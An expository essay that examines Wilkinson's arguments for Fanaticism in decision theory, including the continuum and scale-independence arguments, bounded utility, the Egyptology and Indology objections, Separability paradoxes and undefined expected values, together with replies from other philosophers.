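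These results show that people often ignore risks that plainly matter. But you can accept that a 1% risk matters without caring about a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Distrusting these intuitions also weakens Wilkinson's own case, because his arguments rely on readers' judgments about gambles with tiny probabilities and astronomical payoffs.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith bases a different objection on the limits of human calculation. People can't work out probabilities exactly, so he holds that every rule for making decisions must tolerate some imprecision. Any decision theory lets you ignore outcomes with probability zero, so on Smith's view you may also ignore those with a probability below some small margin ε.

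A margin that can vary between decisions is compatible with Fanaticism, because you can always set it below the smallest probability in the decision. Wilkinson thinks Smith prefers a variable margin. A fixed margin, which the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon endorsed, rules out Fanaticism. Wilkinson replies that the permission to ignore probabilities below ε is itself a rule, so it needs its own margin, which lets you ignore anything below 2ε. Repeating the argument raises the threshold to 3ε, 4ε and eventually 1, when you may ignore every outcome.

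A defender could answer that we need to allow for human error only once. Wilkinson thinks any such limit would be ad hoc, but the limit is fairly natural if the margin reflects how precisely people can estimate probabilities. And even if his reply succeeds, it removes only one reason for ignoring small probabilities, since you could still ignore them because you find Fanaticism unacceptable.

Bradley Monton objects that life is too short for a common defence of expected value theory to cover tiny probabilities. The defence is that if you take the same gamble often enough, your average gain will almost certainly be close to its expected value. But nobody lives long enough to take a one-in-a-billion gamble a billion times. Wilkinson finds this persuasive when a gamble affects only your own life. How well the world goes, however, depends on the choices of countless people, and if they all maximise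 expected value, even very unlikely gambles will eventually succeed. He concedes that you might still reasonably care about how much good you yourself produce.

His reply doesn't fit Dyson's Wager well. At odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, it would take roughly 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to have a good chance of even one success. Wilkinson suggests that the universe may contain infinitely many decision-makers, but the long-run argument also requires the gambles to succeed or fail independently. Donations to positronium research don't, because they all depend on the structure of the same universe and will all fail if that structure is wrong.

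### The continuum argument

Wilkinson gives four arguments for Fanaticism. Two, the Egyptology and Indology objections, concern remote events that a choice can't affect. The other two concern how we trade probability against value. The simpler of these, which he takes from Beckstead, starts with one life saved for certain.

| Step | Lives saved if the gamble succeeds | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
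| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10¹⁰ | 0.999999 |
| 2 | 1 followed by 10¹⁰ zeros | 0.999999² |
| *n* | vastly more again | 0.999999ⁿ |

Each step seems like an excellent trade, because it saves enormously more lives if it succeeds and reduces the chance of success by only one part in a million. But after about 230 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If every step is an improvement, transitivity makes this last gamble better than saving one life for certain. The same reasoning applies to any guaranteed amount and any probability above zero, so Fanaticism follows.

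Besides transitivity, the argument needs a premise Wilkinson calls Minimal Trade-Offs. The premise is that there is a fixed number *r* below 1 such that, whenever you multiply the probability of a payoff by *r*, a large enough increase in the payoff more than makes up for the reduction. The number has to be the same at every step because, if the reductions could keep shrinking, the probabilities might run 1, 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on, without ever falling below one half.

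Wilkinson admits that you can deny Minimal Trade-Offs, which means holding that at some point, perhaps a vague one, no increase in the payoff makes up for a slightly lower probability. He grants that this may be easier to believe than Fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, make it harder to believe that sometimes no larger prize can make up for a slightly lower chance of winning. They do this by dividing one such trade into smaller ones. Suppose a raffle gives a 0.1 chance of saving 1,000 lives, and you think a 0.099 chance of saving lives would be no better, however many it saved. Now change the prize so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives the other 1%. This looks like a clear improvement, since a win almost always saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer.

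A second change of the same kind makes a win save 100,000 lives 99% of the time and 998 lives the other 1%. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 0.099 chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If every change was an improvement, this raffle is better than the original. To avoid that conclusion without giving up transitivity, you have to say that at least one change was not an improvement. But each change multiplies the main prize by ten, and its only downside is that one fewer life is saved in an outcome with a probability of 0.001.

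### Multiplying the stakes

Wilkinson finds his other argument about probability and value more compelling. It relies on Scale Independence, the principle that if one lottery is at least as good as another, it remains so when you multiply every value in both by the same positive number. For example, if saving one life for certain is better than a 0.9 chance of saving two, then saving two for certain is better than a 0.9 chance of saving four. He argues that anyone who denies Fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences in probability matter enormously.

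If you deny Fanaticism, then for some probability and some sure amount, no payoff is large enough to make a gamble with that probability better than the sure amount. For example, you might think that no one-in-a-million gamble, however many lives it might save, is better than saving 100 lives for certain.

You might still think that some one-in-a-million gambles are better than smaller sure amounts, for example that a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten billion lives is better than saving one life for certain. If you multiply the numbers of lives by 100, Scale Independence implies that a one-in-a-million chance of saving a trillion lives is better than saving 100 for certain. You have already denied this, so you have to give up Scale Independence.

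To keep the principle, you have to say that a one-in-a-million chance of a payoff, however large, is never better than a sure gain, however small. Then a list of evenly spaced probabilities from one in a million up to 1 must contain two neighbours, *p* and the slightly higher *q*, such that a payoff at *p*, however large, is never better than a payoff at *q*, however small.

If there were no such pair, then for every two neighbouring probabilities, some payoff at the lower one would be better than some payoff at the higher one. Scale Independence lets you multiply the payoffs until these comparisons form a chain, as in the continuum argument. The chain would end with a one-in-a-million gamble that is better than a sure gain, which you have ruled out. You can space the probabilities as finely as you like, so *p* and *q* can be arbitrarily close together.

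Wilkinson illustrates the result with four lotteries, where the huge payoff is 1 followed by 10¹⁰ zeros:

| Lottery | Payoff | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 1 |
| B | huge | *p* |
| C | tiny | *q* |
| D | huge | *q* |

D is better than B and C, which are both better than A. B is almost the same as D, because they differ only by the small gap between *p* and *q*, and C is almost the same as A, because its payoff is tiny. Yet B is not better than C. Wilkinson sometimes describes C as better than B, but his premises show only that B isn't better than C. He doesn't assume that every pair of lotteries can be ranked, so B and C could be incomparable.

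Some theories do have this feature. Beckstead and Thomas describe one called tail discounting, in which you set a probability threshold and use the very best and very worst outcomes only to break ties. An outcome counts as one of the very best if your chance of doing at least that well is below the threshold. If your chance of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold, then it is no better than a slightly larger chance, just above the threshold, of creating one life. People can rarely state probabilities precisely enough to know whether those probabilities are above or below such a threshold.

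Fanaticism also involves a jump, between no chance of a vast payoff and the smallest positive chance. Wilkinson replies that going from zero to a positive probability is a change of kind, whereas going from *p* to *q* is only a change of degree. He adds that accepting Fanaticism never requires unlimited precision, because for any given payoff some probability is generally low enough to ignore. This holds for finite payoffs, but in Dyson's Wager no probability above zero is low enough to ignore.

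### A ceiling on utility

A popular way to avoid Fanaticism, especially among economists, is to give up Scale Independence and adopt a bounded utility function. In expected utility theory, we rank lotteries by their expected utility, where utility is a number that rises with the value of an outcome but not necessarily in proportion to it. If utility has a ceiling, extra value eventually adds less and less utility.

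For example, let the utility of saving *n* lives be *n*/(*n* + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Saving one life for certain has a utility of about 0.0099. A one-in-a-thousand gamble has an expected utility below 0.001, however many lives it might save, so it is never better than saving one life for certain. But rankings now change with scale:

| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
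| 1 life for certain | 0.010 |
| Even chance of 3 lives | 0.015 |
| 1,000 lives for certain | 0.909 |
| Even chance of 3,000 lives | 0.484 |

The gamble is better when the stakes are small and worse when they are a thousand times larger.

Wilkinson thinks diminishing returns make sense for money but not for moral value. Your first dollar may be worth far more to you than your hundredth, because money is only a means to other things. But each unit of moral value adds the same amount by definition, and under totalism each further life of the same quality adds as much value as the one before.

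He also argues that totalism has no natural unit of value, so we could write the values 1 and 2 as 1,000 and 2,000. This argument is less convincing, because relabelling one life as 1,000 units is not the same as saving 1,000 lives. A ceiling can apply to the number of lives, whatever units we use. Wilkinson allows that a version of totalism with a fixed unit would answer his argument, but he sees no independent reason to accept the added complexity.

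A defender of the ceiling can also agree that every life adds the same value, because utility can reflect caution about risk rather than how good an outcome is. You might accept that saving 3,000 lives is three times as good as saving 1,000, and still prefer saving 1,000 for certain to an even chance of saving 3,000.

Beckstead and Thomas answer that the caution would have to be extreme. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling, and you can choose between two tosses of a fair coin. One gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads, and an hour and one second of misery on tails. With a ceiling, the first toss can be better, because the extra second of misery may lower your utility by more than the extra years can raise it. The probabilities here aren't small, so you can reject this verdict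 without relying on the intuitions about tiny probabilities that Wilkinson distrusts.

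## The argument from remote events, its critics and its repair

Wilkinson's two remaining arguments adapt an old objection from population ethics. Suppose you judge a world by the average well-being of everyone who ever lives, and you are deciding whether to have a child whose well-being would be 60. The child raises the average if everyone else's is 50 and lowers it if everyone else's is 70. Your decision therefore depends partly on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Jeff McMahan and Derek Parfit raised this objection to averaging. Totalism avoids it, because a new life adds the same amount to total well-being whatever happened in the past. But Wilkinson argues that totalists who deny Fanaticism face the same problem when their choices involve risk.

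### When Egypt's value changes the ranking

Background Independence is the principle that adding the same fixed value to every outcome of two lotteries does not change their ranking. For a totalist, the value of life in ancient Egypt is part of every outcome's total. A totalist who rejects the principle must therefore accept that the ranking of today's options can depend on how good life was then.

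Most theories with a ceiling on utility have this problem. An example is the choice between saving 100 lives for certain and an even chance of saving 250, again using the utility function *n*/(*n* + 100), where *n* is the total value of the world.

| Value of unaffected past events | Expected utility, 100 for certain | Expected utility, even chance of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.357 |
| 1,000 | 0.9167 | 0.9175 |

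The sure option is better in the first case and the gamble in the second, though neither option affects the past.

One kind of ceiling avoids this. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, describes the utility function −2⁻ⁿ, which rises towards 0 as the total *n* grows. Adding 10 to every outcome divides every expected utility by 1,024, so the rankings stay the same. But utility falls without limit as the total falls, so for any certain loss, a tiny chance of a large enough catastrophe is worse, which is Fanaticism about bad outcomes.

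### When uncertainty about Egypt changes it

Suppose a totalist accepts Background Independence but denies Fanaticism, so that for some probability ε and sure amount *v*, no gamble yielding *V* with probability ε is better than *v*, however large *V* is. If the totalist is also uncertain about the background value *B*, and *B* is independent of whether the gamble succeeds, they have to compare the gamble plus *B* with the sure amount plus *B*.

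Consider the chance that the total reaches some level *u*. The sure amount makes the difference when *B* alone falls short of *u* by no more than *v*. The gamble makes the difference when it pays off and *B* falls short by no more than *V*. So the gamble plus *B* is at least as likely to reach *u* when

ε × P(*u* − *V* ≤ *B* < *u*) ≥ P(*u* − *v* ≤ *B* < *u*).

If this holds for every *u*, and the left side is strictly greater for some *u*, the gamble plus *B* is better by Stochastic Dominance.

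For example, let *v* = 1, ε = 0.01 and *V* = 1,000. Let *B* follow a Cauchy distribution, a bell shape with very heavy tails, centred on 0 with a scale of 100, so that *B* has an even chance of lying between −100 and 100.

| Level *u* | Left side (gamble) | Right side (sure amount) |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 0.00016 | 0.00003 |
| −48 | 0.0033 | 0.0026 |
| 0 | 0.0047 | 0.0032 |
| 500 | 0.0087 | 0.0001 |

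The left side is larger at every level, and the ratio between the two sides is closest to 1 near −48. The gamble plus *B* is therefore better, even though the gamble has only a 1% chance of paying off. Wilkinson notes that a Cauchy distribution with a scale of at least *v*/ε always has this effect when *V* is large enough, so the same result holds for much smaller probabilities. In one sentence of the paper, he mistakenly says that the safe option dominates, but the rest of his argument requires the gamble to dominate.

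So if you deny Fanaticism, you have to say that the gamble is better when you are uncertain in this way about what Egypt was worth, but no better when you know the amount, whatever it is. Wilkinson finds this absurd, though a less serious problem than a ranking that depends on what actually happened in Egypt.

The example works only if the background could be arbitrarily bad. If you know that Egypt's value cannot have been below some minimum, the gamble can't dominate, because only the sure amount guarantees a total of at least that minimum plus *v*. Wilkinson grants that people may know enough about Egypt to rule out the troublesome distributions. He relies instead on Tarsney's argument that our uncertainty about the number of inhabited planets is wide enough, at least for gambles with a probability of one in a billion or more.

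He also claims that giving any credence to a suitable distribution is enough. That ensures heavy tails, but the middle must be spread out too. If you are 99% sure that the background is worth exactly 0, a sure gain of 1 gives you at least a 99% chance of reaching 1, which a gamble with a 1% chance of winning can't match.

When the uncertainty is wide enough, Stochastic Dominance alone favours the gamble. People who deny Fanaticism then have to make many fanatical-looking choices anyway.

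### The Indology objection

Wilkinson sharpens the argument by moving the uncertainty to the Indus Valley civilisation, which lasted from about 3300 to 1300 BCE and is less well understood than Egypt. In his example, many years of research would reveal exactly how much value it contained. Whatever the answer, you would then be choosing between the gamble and the sure amount, with the same value added to both. By Background Independence, you would conclude that the gamble is no better.

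So you know what you would conclude if you did the research, but you can't adopt that conclusion yet, because until then Stochastic Dominance requires you to rank the gamble higher. Wilkinson considers this inconsistency more absurd than Fanaticism.

### Two contradictions

The objections appeal to the idea that unaffected events shouldn't matter. The most general form of this idea is Separability, the principle that adding the same background lottery to two options never changes their ranking. Beckstead and Thomas had argued from this idea to Fanaticism, using a background correlated with the options. Here is an example of that kind, where the numbers are lives saved.

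| | Probability 0.99 | Probability 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Option X | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Option Y | 0 | 1 |
| Egypt | 1 | 0 |
| X plus Egypt | 1,000,001 | 0 |
| Y plus Egypt | 1 | 1 |

X is clearly better than Y, so Separability implies that X plus Egypt is better than Y plus Egypt. That means a 0.99 chance of saving 1,000,001 people is better than saving one person for certain. Repeated trades of this kind lead to Fanaticism by the continuum argument.

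But Separability can't be true in general if values add up without limit and Stochastic Dominance holds. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane discovered the problem, Zachary Goodsell applied it to population ethics, and Russell used it against the arguments for Fanaticism. Wilkinson explains it in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* with a St Petersburg game and one extra coin. Option H gives the game's prize if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and Option T does the reverse. The two options offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so they are equally good.

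If we add H to both as background, H plus H gives double the prize on heads and nothing on tails. T plus H gives the prize once, whichever way the coin lands.

| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H plus H | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
| T plus H | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |

T plus H is better by Stochastic Dominance, but by Separability the two must be equally good.

This contradiction doesn't depend on Fanaticism. Russell shows that you can keep both Separability and Stochastic Dominance by denying that enough extra value in one place can always make up for a loss in another. For instance, the utility of nearby events and the utility of events in a distant galaxy might each have a ceiling, with total utility being their sum. Events unaffected by a choice then never matter to it, and Fanaticism is false. But once the distant galaxy is close to its ceiling, no improvement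 there can make up for a serious loss here.

The Indology objection leads to a contradiction of its own. It relies on what Russell calls Negative Reflection, the principle that if one option is not better than another whatever the answer to some question, it is not better overall. A problem from Russell and Yoaav Isaacs shows that fanatics violate this principle too.

If two independent St Petersburg games are the same except that every prize in the first is larger by 1, the first is better by Stochastic Dominance. But if the first is played and pays 1,025, someone who maximises expected value would then prefer the second, because its expected value is still infinite. The same is true whatever the first game pays. People who accept Fanaticism for other reasons face the same problem, although the prizes may have to grow faster.

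The fanatic therefore prefers the first game while knowing that any result would reverse that preference. This is at least as strange as the Indology case, where research would only remove a preference. Wilkinson also cannot easily dismiss the games as unrealistic, because his own argument relies on a background with infinitely many possible values.

Negative Reflection has a further problem for anyone who thinks some outcomes are incomparable, as Wilkinson does about some infinite worlds. In Russell's example, neither a hike nor a show is better than the other, and adding a free sticker to the hike doesn't make it better than the show. One option gives you the hike and a sticker on heads and the show on tails. Another gives you the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first is better by Stochastic Dominance, since it offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of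 a sticker. But it isn't better given either result of the coin toss.

### Separability for independent events

One response is to limit Separability to backgrounds with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell considers this but suspects that any reason to accept the limited principle would also support the general one. Wilkinson adds that the limited principle doesn't rule out the original absurdity, because your choice could still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

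He proposes to limit Separability to backgrounds that are probabilistically independent of the options, so that learning how the options turn out gives no information about the background. This blocks the contradiction, because H is not independent of itself. It also blocks Beckstead and Thomas's argument, in which events in Egypt are correlated with the options. But the Cauchy example still works, because its background is independent. The gamble plus *B* is better than the sure amount plus *B*, so the gamble itself must be better, which is Fanaticism.

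Wilkinson says that, as far as he can tell, the new principle is compatible with Stochastic Dominance and Fanaticism. This is correct, because there is a transitive ranking that satisfies all three principles. It ranks one option as at least as good as another whenever adding some independent background to both makes the first at least as likely as the second to reach each level of value.

Consistency doesn't explain why independence should matter, so Wilkinson supports the restriction with the Sure, Same-But-Shifted Thing Principle. Suppose one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, and the answers change the choice only by adding the same amount to every value. Then the first option is at least as good overall. The principle applies in the Indus Valley case because each discovery leaves you with the same choice, shifted by whatever the civilisation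 was worth. It doesn't apply in the two-games case, where each result leaves you with a different choice, such as between 3 and an unplayed game or between 5 and an unplayed game.

This is a reasonable distinction, but the principle covers only one of the two cases the argument needs. It implies that if the sure amount is at least as good as the gamble, it remains so when you add an independent background. It implies nothing if the two are incomparable. Tarsney has defended a theory on which Stochastic Dominance is the only rule for comparing lotteries. That theory satisfies both Background Independence and the Same-But-Shifted principle, but it denies Fanaticism because it treats the gamble and the sure amount as incomparable. Wilkinson could fix this by adding a matching principle for "not better", which the same intuition seems to support.

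### The cost of the repair

The repaired argument proves much more than Fanaticism. As Wilkinson points out, whenever one option has a higher expected value than another, some independent background makes the first option dominate the second. His premises therefore imply almost everything that expected value theory does, except that options with equal expected values must be equally good. For example, they imply that a 51% chance of saving 2,000 people is better than saving 1,000 for certain, because its expected value is 1,020.

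The closer the expected values are, the wider the background has to be. If the earlier 1% gamble yields only 101, a Cauchy background with a scale of 100 no longer makes it dominate, but one with a scale of 10,000 does. Wilkinson mistakenly says that 100 is enough here too, but this doesn't affect his conclusion.

This weakens the argument's appeal to the people Wilkinson set out to persuade, who reject expected value theory. Many of them reject it because they think some caution about risk is reasonable, even at ordinary probabilities. They now have to choose between that caution and the independence of their choices from remote events. Some may give up that independence, since the backgrounds that cause trouble are unusual, while choices like the one between 1,000 lives and a 51% chance of 2,000 are easy to understand.

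Russell concludes more generally that the sweeping versions of Separability and Reflection count against Fanaticism, and that only restricted versions support it. He thinks the need for restrictions may be a sign that something is wrong with the underlying ideas, though he doesn't conclude that Fanaticism is false.

In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk answers this worry while defending a different argument. A rescuer can head for an island with one person on it and be certain to reach it, or head for an island with four people and have a 1/3 chance of reaching it. Suppose nobody knows who is where, and each of the five is equally likely to be the one alone. Heading for the small island gives each person a 3/15 chance of survival, and heading for the large one gives each person 4/15, so the large island is better. Since it shouldn't matter who is on which island, the large island is still better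 when the rescuer knows. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero if the large island has enough people.

This argument also leads to contradictions when there are infinitely many possible people, so its principles need restricting as well. Kowalczyk suggests that "better" has no determinate meaning in such cases, just as there may be no single correct way to compare the sizes of infinite collections. There would then be no fact about which principle to restrict, and Fanaticism would be true whichever one we chose. That makes the restrictions less arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out keeping a general principle and giving up Fanaticism, as Russell's alternatives do. Bottomley and Williamson continued the debate with *On the Offense against Fanaticism* (2024), published in *Ethics*, the same journal as Wilkinson's original paper.

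### When expected value is undefined

The Cauchy distribution also causes trouble for expected value theory. The chance of a value near *v* shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*v*², so values of that size contribute about *v* × 1/*v*² = 1/*v* to the expected value. These contributions add up to infinity on the positive side and minus infinity on the negative side, which leaves the total undefined. If the background has this distribution, expected value theory can't rank any two options, even when one adds a saved life to every outcome of the other.

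Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that the real future may be like this. He imagines civilisation spreading into clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually isolates from one another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and he assumes that founding is at least as likely as dying out. If the two are equally likely, the clusters' combined lifespan is certain to be finite, but very large totals are likely enough to make the expected total infinite. Since life in the clusters might be good or bad on average, the future's expected value is undefined. He acknowledges that the model is speculative, but any nonzero probability that it is right makes the expected value of every option undefined.

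One solution is to be cautious about risk, using a utility function that flattens as outcomes become extremely good or bad. Wilkinson acknowledges that this would work, and its success gives people who favour caution a new argument. But he prefers to extend expected value theory because he wants to keep its neutrality about risk.

His extension, called Invariant Value Theory, has a version that compares two options percentile by percentile. You line up the outcomes of each from worst to best and subtract the second option's value from the first's at each percentile. You then add up the differences, leaving out a small fraction ε at each end, and see what happens as ε shrinks to zero. In symbols, option A is at least as good as option B if

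lim (ε → 0) ∫ from ε to 1 − ε of [*v*_A(*P*) − *v*_B(*P*)] d*P* ≥ 0,

where *v*_A(*P*) is the value of A at percentile *P*. Saving a child whose survival doesn't affect the distant future adds the same amount at every percentile, so it counts as an improvement.

If the distant future is more likely to be good than bad, the theory implies that any increase in the chance that the future happens, or that it goes well, is better than any finite benefit now. Wilkinson expects every faithful extension of expected value theory to imply the same. But he allows that the correct model of the future might have a defined expected value, or that the plausible models together might produce a distribution that even his theory can't handle.

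The theory also violates Independence, a standard axiom of expected value theory. Under this axiom, if A is at least as good as B, then a chance of A is at least as good as the same chance of B, provided that the remaining probability goes to the same third option in both cases. Wilkinson thinks this violation is acceptable, because he has proved elsewhere that any theory that keeps Independence must give up some other very plausible condition.
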